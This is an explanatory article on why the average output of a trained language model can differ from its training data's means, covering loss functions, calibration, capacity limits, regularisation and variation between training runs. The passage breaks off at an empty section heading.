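# Why the mean of training data need not equal the mean output of a trained language model

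## What it means for outputs to match the training data

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and writes new text by drawing from those probabilities. Developers train it to predict the contents of a corpus, a very large collection of documents that come mostly from the web. Under narrow conditions, it is a theorem that if 5% of the documents are recipes, 5% of the output will be recipes too. People often suppose that average documents must also produce average output in the sense of mediocre writing, but the theorem does not cover that sense of "average".

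The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a context, which is all the text before the token to be predicted, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During pre-training, the first and longest stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the corpus. This produces a base model. Companies usually then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on chosen examples, people's preferences or automatic rewards. To generate text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before each draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

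Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a base model is also a distribution over complete texts. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model this way, as a probability distribution over strings. A next-token model could in principle put some probability on texts that never end, but *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a proof that common models do not.

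Texts can't be averaged directly, so a mean requires a statistic, which is any number computed from a text, such as its length, or 1 if it contains a certain word and 0 if it doesn't. The data mean is the average of that statistic over the training texts, and the output mean is its average over texts the model generates.

In a toy corpus, every document consists of the request "name a colour" and a one-word answer. The answer is red in 60% of the documents, blue in 30% and green in 10%. If a statistic is 1 when the answer is red and 0 otherwise, its data mean is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6. The mean number of letters in the answer is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5, although no single answer has that length. A model's outputs can match the data mean for one of these statistics without matching it for the other.

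Real statistics can be much harder to compute. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to estimate the share of politically slanted documents in several open corpora. In a sample of about 474,000 documents from the Dolma 3 corpus, the models labelled 3.84% as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. On news articles that people had already labelled, the same method identified only 59% of the left-leaning articles, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the 3.84% figure is probably too low. The team also excluded code and mathematics before sampling, and including them would make both percentages smaller.

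### Four things people call an average

In its narrowest sense, "average" means the mean of a statistic, which in the colour corpus is a single number, 0.6 for "says red". People also use "average" for the whole distribution, 60/30/10, and matching that is a much stricter requirement. A model that produced red 60% of the time, green 40% and blue never would match the mean for "says red" but not the distribution. For this reason, *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021), which compared text sampled from models with Wikipedia articles, treats a difference in means as only a weak test of whether two sets of text are alike.

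Outputs can also match the data's most common answer, which here is red. Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to distinguish this from matching the distribution. A model that completes sentences about coin tosses should write "heads" about as often as it appears in the corpus, whereas a model asked for a best guess should always pick the likelier side. The two goals also conflict in the colour corpus if the task is to guess the answer in a document picked at random. Always guessing red succeeds 60% of the time, while guessing in the corpus's own proportions succeeds 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. The better guesser's outputs have a mean of 1 for "says red", compared with 0.6 in the data, and this difference is not a fault in the model.

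In real corpora, the mean can be far from the most common value. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) reports document lengths in seven web corpora. In one of them, RedPajama-V2, the mean was 1,137 tokens, the median 603 and the most common length 12.

The fourth sense is middling quality, which is usually what people have in mind when they say that a model can only average other writers' choices. Quality has a mean only if it can be measured on a scale, and some answers, such as "red" and "green", don't differ in quality. Even with a scale, a model that matched its corpus would produce excellent, mediocre and dreadful texts in the same proportions as the corpus, rather than only mediocre ones.

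None of these averages describes the world outside the corpus, so a model could match the mean of its training data perfectly and still be wrong about the world. For example, Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to call bananas green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

### The baseline

Write D(x) for the share of the corpus that text x makes up, M(x) for the probability that the model generates x, and f(x) for the value of the statistic. Then, summing over all possible texts,

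data mean = Σ D(x) f(x)

output mean = Σ M(x) f(x)

output mean − data mean = Σ [M(x) − D(x)] f(x)

If M and D are the same distribution, every bracket is zero, so the means agree for every statistic with a finite mean. Conversely, if the means agree for every statistic, they agree for the statistic "is exactly this text", whichever text is chosen, so the two distributions are equal. The baseline is therefore a model whose distribution over whole texts equals the corpus distribution, sampled without a prompt at temperature 1. Its long-run output means equal the data means, but a finite sample can differ. In 1,000 draws from a perfect model of the colour corpus, the share of red would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of 60%.

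The algebra is trivial. Getting M to equal D, and then drawing from M without distortion, takes a good deal more:

1. The comparison corpus is the one the model trained on, with each document counted as often as training counted it.
2. The corpus distribution gets the best possible score under the training objective, and the model is flexible enough to represent it.
3. Training reaches that point, with enough data, and the result does not depend on the luck of a particular run.
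4. Drawing one token at a time reproduces the distribution over whole texts, so that early errors do not grow and texts end where they should.
5. Nobody interferes with the draw. The temperature is 1, every token stays eligible, and there is no prompt.
6. No later training, whether on chosen examples or on rewards, moves the model towards a different target.

Sampling without a prompt matters more for a mixed corpus than for the toy one. Every document in the toy corpus opens with the same request, so prompting the model with "name a colour" makes no difference. In a mixed corpus, a prompt selects a subset of the documents, and the mean of that subset can be far from the mean of the whole corpus.

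Read literally, the baseline also describes a model that could only recite its training documents, because the corpus is a finite list of them. Developers hope the model will instead match the wider population of texts from which the corpus was sampled. A common feature has nearly the same mean in the corpus as in that population, but a rare feature may not.

Base models come fairly close to the baseline on coarse statistics. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, prompted base models with only the start-of-text token, drew 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each at temperature 1, and used a classifier to sort them into domains such as web pages, code and books. Each model's share of web-like text correlated at 0.916 with the share of web pages in its training data. Features of style, such as sentence length, tracked the data less well. A high correlation doesn't show that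 the shares are equal, since the correlation would be perfect even if every model wrote a tenth too much web-like text.

Mansour and Heckel compared the proportion of each source in a model's outputs with its proportion in the training data. They used two small models with known training mixtures, one of four sources and one of seven. They generated 2,048 texts from each model, starting each text from a single random token, and used a classifier to assign the texts to their likely sources. The estimated proportions were close to the true ones for most sources. The main discrepancy was between Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and C4, a filtered part of Common Crawl, so the error may come more from the classifier than from the model. In another experiment, they drew the first token from the distribution of first tokens in the model's training data. This kind of prompt does not skew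 the outputs, because a perfect model would draw its first token from the same distribution.

Researchers cannot run the same test on a chat assistant because, as Mansour and Heckel note, it tends to answer a bare token with a greeting and an offer of help. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used short, topic-neutral inputs instead. They found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while the most common subject for Meta's Llama was literature, at 9.1%. These output means show that model families differ, but without the training corpora to calculate the data means, nobody can say how much of the difference was already in the data.

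Ceron and colleagues measured the political stances of both the training documents and the models. Across eight policy issues, the two correlated at 0.88 on average. But they measured the models' stances by prompting them with statements to support or oppose, so the result shows that the models and their training data lean the same way on the same issues, but does not test whether they lean equally far.

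### Which training data

In practice, many comparisons fail the first condition. Developers make a long series of choices in turning the raw web into the tokens that a model trains on, and each choice changes the data mean. Suppose the colour corpus has ten documents, six of them red, and four of the six are copies of a single page. Keeping only one of those four leaves three red, three blue and one green, and the data mean of "says red" falls from 60% to 43%. If the developer then includes the green page three times because it seems especially good, the mean falls to 33%.

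Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document this process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths, repetitive text and languages other than English removed 84.6% of them. Deduplication then cut the remaining 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. Together with scientific PDFs, code and a few smaller sources, these made up the Dolma 3 pool of 9.31 trillion tokens. The model did not train on the pool either. It trained on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens drawn from it in different proportions:

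| Source | Tokens in pool | Share of pool | Tokens in mix | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.37% | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 0.23% | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
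| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

A model that reproduced the mix perfectly would write code more than four times as often as it appears in the pool. Anyone who mistook the pool for the training data would wrongly conclude that the model overproduces code relative to its training data. The dataset card for the Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma 3 Pool* warns against confusing the two and directs readers to the mix for the actual training data.

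Ettinger and colleagues chose the mixture weights to do well on a set of benchmark tasks, not to represent the web. They trained many tiny models on different blends, used the results to predict which blend would do best on those tasks, and adopted it, subject to a cap on repetition. Within each web topic, they also favoured documents that a classifier rated highly. In their example, the bottom 40% of documents are left out and the top 5% appear seven times.

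*K2-V2* (2025), another open model, weights documents differently, using the number of copies of a page on the web as a rough sign of its quality. Documents with two to five duplicates count three times in its mix, and those with more than a thousand count ten times. Even basic filtering changes the mean document length. The seven corpora that Mansour and Heckel measured all derive from Common Crawl, but their means range from 477 tokens in C4 to 1,235 in DCLM-Baseline.

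The data mean also depends on whether we count documents or tokens. Scientific PDFs make up about 1% of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool but 10% of its tokens. Either figure can serve as a data mean, as long as we count the output the same way.

Pre-training also does not always use the same data mix throughout. After the 5.93 trillion tokens, the Olmo 3 base models were trained on another 100 billion in a stage called midtraining. Web pages supplied only about 27% of the tokens in this stage, while synthetic text, much of it written by other language models, supplied more than half. Midtraining accounts for under 2% of all the tokens, so it barely affects their mean, but it came near the end of pre-training and was intended to change what the model could do.

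Many developers don't publish their training corpus, so researchers have to use a substitute. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) divides a feature's frequency in model output by its frequency in human text. It uses the same baseline sample of 100,000 documents from the Pile, an open corpus, both for models trained on the Pile and for models whose corpora are closed. For the closed models, part of any gap between output and baseline may come from differences between the Pile and their actual training data.

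## What the loss function asks the model to learn

The loss function is the formula that scores each prediction. Training lowers the average loss, so the target of training is whichever prediction makes that average lowest. Different loss functions can therefore have very different targets on the same data.

### Four loss functions on one data set

Suppose half the values in a data set are 0 and half are 10, so the mean is 5, and a model must predict a value with no other information. Under squared error, the loss for a prediction of c is c² when the value is 0 and (10 − c)² when it is 10. The average loss is lowest at c = 5, a value that never occurs in the data. Under absolute error, every prediction from 0 to 10 is equally good, because moving away from one value moves the prediction the same distance towards the other. All these predictions are medians of the data. Under zero-one error,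 the loss is 1 for a wrong value and 0 for a right one, so the best prediction is a most common value, here either 0 or 10.

Pre-training uses log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, which scores the probabilities a model gives to possible values instead of a single predicted value. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the value that occurred. If half the training values are 0 and half are 10, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half.

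| Loss function | Best prediction | Average loss at the best prediction | Output mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Absolute error | Any number from 0 to 10 | 5 | Anything from 0 to 10 |
| Zero-one error | 0 or 10 | 0.5 | 0 or 10 |
| Log loss | 50% on 0, 50% on 10 | 0.69 (natural logarithm) | 5 |

If half the training values are 0 and half are 10, a model trained with squared error produces 5 every time, as in the popular picture of a model that blends its sources. Sampling from a model trained with log loss produces 0 half the time and 10 half the time, so its outputs also average 5, although none of them is 5.

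The contrast between squared error and log loss depends on what the model predicts as well as on the loss formula. Suppose a developer codes the answers in the colour corpus as lists, with red as (1, 0, 0), blue as (0, 1, 0) and green as (0, 0, 1). The mean of the lists is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is the distribution of answers, so squared error on the lists has the same target as log loss. In this sense a language model does average its data, but it averages records of which token came next, so the result is a set of probabilities rather than a blended text.

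### Why log loss recovers the distribution

For a given context, write p(v) for the share of occasions on which token v came next and q(v) for the model's probability. The average log loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(v) log q(v) = −Σ p(v) log p(v) + Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The first part is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The second is the KL divergence, the extra log loss that the model suffers compared with a model that has the true distribution. The logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only when t is 1. Therefore, summing over the tokens that occur,

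−KL = Σ p(v) log [q(v) / p(v)] ≤ Σ p(v) [q(v) / p(v) − 1] = Σ q(v) − 1 ≤ 0

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. In the colour corpus, a model that gives 60/30/10 has a log loss of 0.898, and one that gives equal thirds has a loss of 1.099. A model that always says red has an infinite loss, because it gives no probability to answers that occur in the corpus.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) averages this split over all contexts and calls the two parts irreducible and reducible loss. The result also extends from single tokens to whole texts. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum of their next-token divergences, each weighted by the probability that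 a text begins with that context. If the next-token predictions are right in every context, the distribution over texts is also right, and every output mean equals its data mean.

The ideal optimum of log loss reproduces every mean of the training data, even though the loss is nonlinear and the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. The nonlinearity determines how heavily the loss penalizes each error, and the optimum has no errors. The means can therefore differ only if something keeps the model from reaching this optimum or moves the optimum elsewhere.

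### A weaker condition for matching one mean

A model can match some means without reaching the optimum. Language models compute a score for each token, take the exponential of each score and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the score for token v includes a bias b(v), a free parameter that is the same in every context. On one training example, the slope of the log loss with respect to b(v) is

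q(v) − 1 if v came next, and q(v) if it did not

Averaged over the training examples, the slope of the loss is the average predicted probability of v minus the frequency of v in the training text. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the two are equal. This holds however poor the rest of the model is, but only on average over contexts from the training text. It need not hold for contexts the model has written itself, where errors can build up.

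*A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) describes the biases as a distribution that does not depend on context and multiplies the part of the prediction that does. It proposes setting the biases to match the tokens' overall frequencies before training starts. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that bias parameters near the output of two older models, BERT and GPT-2, are related to word frequency in their training corpora.

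Many recent models have no separate bias for each token, but they can produce a similar effect. Liu, Arora and colleagues (*The Direction of Ignorance*, 2026) examined the matrix that converts a model's final internal state into token scores. In the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, they found a single direction in which shifting the state changes each token's score roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They estimated the frequencies from the Pile, even for models trained on other corpora. A single direction provides only one adjustable quantity, so it can make common tokens more or less likely as a group but cannot correct each token's frequency separately.

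The same reasoning extends from tokens to any statistic of a whole text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, use an operation called exponential tilting. Starting from a model M and a statistic f, they define

M_α(x) = M(x) exp[α f(x)] / Z(α)

where Z(α) rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A positive α makes texts with a high value of f more likely, and a negative α makes them less likely. The average log loss of the tilted model on whole texts is the old loss, minus α times the data mean of f, plus log Z(α). The slope of log Z(α) is the mean of f under the tilted model, so

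slope of the loss = output mean of the tilted model − data mean

At α = 0, the slope of the loss is the original model's output mean of f minus the data mean. A small tilt in the right direction therefore lowers the loss unless the two means are equal. When they are equal, no tilt along f can lower it, because the slope is zero at α = 0 and only increases with α.

Suppose a model of the colour corpus gives red 70%, blue 20% and green 10%. For the statistic "says red", the gap is 0.1. The best tilt multiplies the probability of red by about 0.64 and rescales, which gives red 60%, blue 27% and green 13%. The log loss falls from 0.927 to 0.905. The mean for red is now right, but blue is still too rare and green has become too common. Correcting those errors requires a tilt along another statistic, which would lower the loss to 0.898.

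Braverman and colleagues also prove that the best tilt lowers the loss by at least the square of the gap divided by twice the largest variance of the statistic. In the example, the variance cannot exceed 0.25, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.02, and the actual reduction is about 0.023. Large gaps in common statistics therefore add substantially to the loss, and training strongly favors removing them. Small gaps, or gaps in a statistic that varies widely from text to text, may add very little.

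The condition does not guarantee that training will find the tilt. A bias changes one token at a time, whereas an exact tilt of whole texts requires a sum over every possible text, which is impractical. A gap is likely to disappear only if the model's parameters can approximate the tilt that would remove it.

### Calibration in base models

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When it gives a probability of 70% to each of many events, about 70% of them should happen. Two papers from 2025 use the tilting argument to explain why base models tend to be calibrated.

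*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers the set of texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. It compares the share of the model's output that falls in this set with the share of the training distribution that does. The difference between the two shares is the slope of the loss when the probabilities of all texts in the set are scaled up or down together. This rescaling is a tilt along the statistic "belongs to the set". If the model is flexible enough to approximate it, training should make the difference small. As evidence, the paper reprints OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

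Their main conclusion is that matching this mean can make another mean differ between the training data and the model's output. Even if the training data contain no false statements, a calibrated base model will produce some when it cannot distinguish plausible falsehoods from facts. The mean of "contains a falsehood" is then zero in the data and positive in the output. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but its log loss would be very high.

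*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the meanings of answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts but the same answer to a question about the capital of France, so the paper adds up the probabilities of all the texts that give the same answer. A model's confidence is the total probability of its most likely answer. If that answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where the confidence is 70%, shifting some probability away from it on all those questions would lower the loss. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss.

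Pre-training may not remove all such errors. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it removes the ones that are easy for the model to correct, but they have only partial proofs of this. They tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of questions on mathematics and general knowledge. For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that answer was correct. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, and small models did about as well as large ones.

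Base models were poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems before answering. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the sample, so the models were underconfident. The theory predicts this exception, because a next-token model can make an answer more likely only by adjusting its probabilities from the first token onwards, and it may not have a good estimate of which answer it will reach until the reasoning is complete. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

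This is good evidence that pre-training corrects errors well beyond the level of single tokens. But it covers only the most likely answer, and only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect the same result on questions designed around common misconceptions. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested calibration on single tokens. They fitted corrections to 45 publicly available versions of models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. The corrections could use a model's predicted probabilities but not the context. On text held back from the fitting, they reduced log loss by less than 0.34%. A more flexible correction might reduce it further, so the result shows only that simple recalibration gains very little.

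Calibration is also a much weaker property than matching the distribution. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall token frequencies is perfectly calibrated. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens, the model gives "the" a probability of 5% everywhere, and "the" is the next token 5% of the time. Text sampled from this model would contain each token in the right proportion but would have no grammatical structure.

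### When the model cannot fit the data

The proof that log loss recovers the distribution relies on the model being able to represent any distribution. If it cannot, training selects the closest one it can represent, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose the model can fit only a single bell curve to the zeros and tens. Log loss is then lowest for a curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. The output mean matches the data mean, but about 45% of the output lies between 2 and 8, where there are no data, and another 32% lies below 0 or above 10. A narrow curve around 10 would resemble half of the data more closely, but its log loss would be much higher because it would give the zeros almost no probability.

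The matching condition explains which statistics have the same mean in the data and the output. Changing the centre and width of a bell curve tilts it along the value and its square, so the means of both match. No such change can split the curve into two peaks, so the fraction of values between 2 and 8 is 0 in the data but 0.45 in the output.

A model that cannot use context can match the letter frequencies in its training data and still produce texts that never occur there. Suppose half the texts in a corpus are AA and half are BB. A model that uses only letter frequencies gives A and B equal probability at both positions. It generates AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, so half its output is mixed pairs. Its log loss per pair is 1.39, compared with 0.69 for a model that uses the first letter to predict the second, because it makes the same prediction after A as after B.

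Kalai and colleagues give a more natural example using trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should end with "his mind". In both cases, the model predicts the pronoun from only the words "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, any trigram model must get the ending wrong at least half the time.

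A model that cannot tell two contexts apart generally predicts a weighted average of what follows each. This is probably the closest log loss comes to the popular idea of averaging. The model averages probabilities, so it still writes "her" or "his" rather than something in between.

Large modern models are far more flexible than a trigram model, but they still differ from their data. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared Pythia models with the exact optimum for their corpus, the Pile. For an unrestricted model, the optimal probability of a token in a given context is the fraction of the context's occurrences in the corpus that are followed by that token. On 20% of the sampled contexts, the model's probability for any set of next tokens was within 0.56 percentage points of the optimum, but there was a long tail of contexts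 where the two distributions differed greatly. Agreement generally improved with model size and training, but it was surprisingly poor in frequent contexts that many different tokens could follow.

Most contexts of even moderate length occur only once in the corpus, and their optimal prediction is the one token that followed. Izzo therefore sampled contexts of various lengths and frequencies in roughly equal numbers, so the 20% figure does not describe ordinary text. Not every mismatch is a defect, because the counts for a rare context may be a poor guide to what usually follows it.

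One suspected cause is the output layer. A model computes its token scores from a final state of a few thousand numbers, but the vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens or more, so the scores cannot vary independently across all contexts. This limit is known as the softmax bottleneck. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that it can prevent a model from matching the true distribution. The model can still rank the most likely token first and bring that token's probability as close as desired to the true value, so any unavoidable error falls on the rest of the distribution.

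Izzo tested whether the bottleneck explains the mismatch in Pythia. He kept the 2.8-billion-parameter model's limit of 2,560 dimensions, removed every other constraint, and fitted the best possible scores to about 84,000 contexts. These scores fit much more closely than those of any fully trained Pythia model, including the largest. The limit on the output layer therefore does not explain most of the mismatch on these contexts, although it might matter more across the roughly 300 billion predictions made in training.

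Larger models get closer to the optimum. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the reducible part of the log loss on recent web text and found that it fell as a power of model size. From their fits, a tenfold increase in parameters removes about 36% to 51% of the reducible loss, depending on the model family. These figures rely on an estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. Liu, Arora and colleagues found that larger models also tend to rely less on overall token frequencies when they have plenty of context, perhaps because they extract more information from it.

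### Penalties that move the optimum

Developers often add a penalty to the loss, a practice called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Unlike limited capacity, a penalty changes the optimum itself, so even a perfectly flexible model with perfect training would not match the data distribution.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) shows that label smoothing makes the training target a mixture of the data distribution and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, as if a small fraction of the next tokens had been drawn at random. If the vocabulary contained only the three colours and the random fraction were 10%, the optimal model for the colour corpus would answer red 57% of the time, blue 30% and green 12%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would answer red 54% of the time, blue 27%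 and green 9%, and the remaining 10% would be spread evenly over the other tokens.

For models that predict from a fixed number of previous tokens, Malagutti and colleagues prove that label smoothing has the same optimum as adding a constant to every count, a much older technique. With ten colour documents, adding one to each colour's count changes 6, 3 and 1 to 7, 4 and 2, so the share of red falls from 60% to 54%. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, prove that label smoothing never allows a probability of exactly zero. They consider this undesirable for generating language, where most tokens are wrong in most contexts, and recommend other penalties.

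*Adaptive Label Smoothing with Self-Knowledge in Natural Language Generation* (2022) mentions drawing the random tokens according to overall token frequencies instead of from a uniform distribution. The average predicted probability of each token over the training contexts then stays the same, because the mixture adds each token in proportion to how often it already occurs. The predictions in individual contexts still change, so a common word such as "the" becomes more likely where it does not belong.

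A confidence penalty rewards entropy, so it favours predictions that spread probability more evenly. If the penalised loss is the log loss minus 0.1 times the entropy of the prediction, the optimal prediction for the colour corpus moves to about 58% red, 31% blue and 11% green. As with uniform label smoothing, probability shifts from common answers to rare ones.

Weight decay, which is standard in pre-training large language models, favours small parameters. In its simplest form, it adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, where λ sets the strength. For a token with its own bias, the matching condition becomes

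average predicted probability − training frequency = −λ b(v)

With this penalty, the means differ unless the bias is zero. In a model of the colour corpus whose only parameters are three biases, a deliberately strong λ of 0.1 gives about 54% red, 30% blue and 16% green. Developers often exempt biases from weight decay, but penalising any other parameter that controls a tilt also makes the optimum stop short of the point where the means match.

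Developers accept these distortions because they hope to improve predictions on text missing from the corpus. Without smoothing, a model built from counts gives zero probability to any text containing a sequence absent from its training data, however reasonable the text is.

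## How limited data and random training runs shift the output

A single distribution minimizes the log loss, but a real training run only gets near it, and where the run ends up depends partly on chance. Before training starts, software fills the model's parameters with random numbers. It then shuffles the documents and processes them in small groups called minibatches, adjusting the parameters after each group, so the order and grouping of the documents affect the result. The corpus is also a sample, and a crawl of the web on another day would have collected different pages.

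A number called the seed sets the random choices in a training run, so researchers can measure the effect of those choices by changing only the seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) did this with models of 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 across five runs with different initial parameters, 0.0072 across five runs with different data orders, and 0.0082 when both varied. If the two effects were independent, varying both would have given about 0.0105, so either kind of randomness alone seems to produce most of the variation. The variation in loss is small, but models with nearly the same loss can still produce different outputs.

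### One run and the average of many

Suppose two training runs on the colour corpus produce the models in the first two rows of this table. The last column is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Log loss | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.003 | 0.665 |
| Run B | 40% | 45% | 15% | 0.979 | 0.385 |
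| Average of the two runs | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.991 | 0.525 |
| A perfect model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.898 | 0.460 |

Averaged over the two runs, each colour appears exactly as often as it does in the data. But a developer releases only one model, so its users will see red either 80% or 40% of the time. The most likely colour also differs between the runs, so with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, run A would always output red and run B would always output blue.

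The average collision probability is 0.525, well above the data's 0.46, even though the average probabilities match the data exactly. This follows from Jensen's inequality. If a function curves upwards, as squaring does, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. For example, 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6, whose square is 0.36, but their squares average 0.40. The collision probability is a sum of squares, so any variation between runs raises its average.

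Log loss curves upwards too. The two runs have an average loss of 0.991, but a model that averaged their probabilities would have the lowest possible loss, 0.898. Developers can reduce loss this way by combining several models into an ensemble, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that varying either the initial parameters or the data order provides most of the benefit.

Jensen's inequality does not affect the mean of "says red", which is the probability of red. It can affect the means of longer texts, because the probability of a text is a product of token probabilities. If each document contained two independent answers, both would be red in 36% of documents. Run A would produce two reds 64% of the time and run B 16%, an average of 40%. So the average distribution over whole texts can be wrong even if every next-token probability is right on average over runs.

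### Why outputs can be too varied or not varied enough

Real training procedures also have biases that remain after averaging over runs. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, separate the effects of bias from those of variation between runs. In a given context, let p(v) be the true probability of token v and q(v) the probability that one run learns. The bias b(v) is the average of q(v) over many runs, minus p(v). Writing C for the collision probability, they show that

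average of C(q) − C(p) = Σ variance of q(v) + Σ b(v)² + 2 Σ p(v) b(v)

The variance and the squared bias can never be negative, so they always push towards too little variety. The last term, which measures how the bias aligns with the true distribution, can have either sign. It is negative when training leaves common tokens with too little probability, and positive when it gives them too much. In the colour corpus, keeping the variation between runs A and B but shifting their average gives these results:

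| Average over runs (red/blue/green) | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 | +0.065 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.065 | 0.020 | −0.100 | −0.015 |
| 70/20/10 | 0.065 | 0.020 | +0.060 | +0.145 |

A limited sample of data produces variance even if training is otherwise perfect. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the proportions in n documents drawn at random from a population with 60% red, 30% blue and 10% green. The model has no bias, but its variance term is (1 − 0.46)/n. This term adds to the population's collision probability of 0.46, so the average collision probability is 0.514 with ten documents and 0.4605 with a thousand.

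The collision gap also has a limit. Skobelev and colleagues prove that its size cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL

The collision probability is the probability that two independent draws agree. The probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most the total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. The KL divergence for two independent draws is twice that for one draw, so the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the one-draw KL divergence. For run A, the gap is 0.205 and the limit is 0.32. For run B, they are 0.075 and 0.28.

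A model whose log loss is close enough to the optimum must therefore have nearly the right amount of variety. But this limit is rarely useful for long texts, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over 500 tokens. The square root of 5 is more than 2, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

To see how the terms behave in practice, Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 10,000 models, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes. Every model had its own sample of data, initial parameters and minibatches.

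One language had 1,024 tokens, and each token's probability depended on the previous 16. The models could represent this language exactly, so limited capacity could not explain their errors. They started from random parameters, which made their initial predictions far too even, and trained on 32,000 to 1 million sequences. After training, their output was still too varied with the smallest samples, but not varied enough at most sample sizes. The alignment term stayed negative throughout, but variance and squared bias usually outweighed it.

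For the other language, which had 50,000 tokens, the models were first trained to favour the 32 most common tokens. This roughly imitates a model that has already learned from similar but not identical text. After further training on 500 sequences from the language itself, the average collision probability was about 4.5 times the true value, mainly because the runs differed so much. The alignment term was positive only for samples of about 2,300 to 21,500 sequences, where it accounted for at most 31% of the gap.

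The languages, model sizes and starting points all differed, so the comparison does not show which matters most. But the results contradict the common assumption that training on limited data always leads to mode collapse, in which output is less varied than its target. With more data, variety moved towards the target level, as it did in the paper's fine-tuning experiments on surveys and computer code.

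### Differences between real training runs

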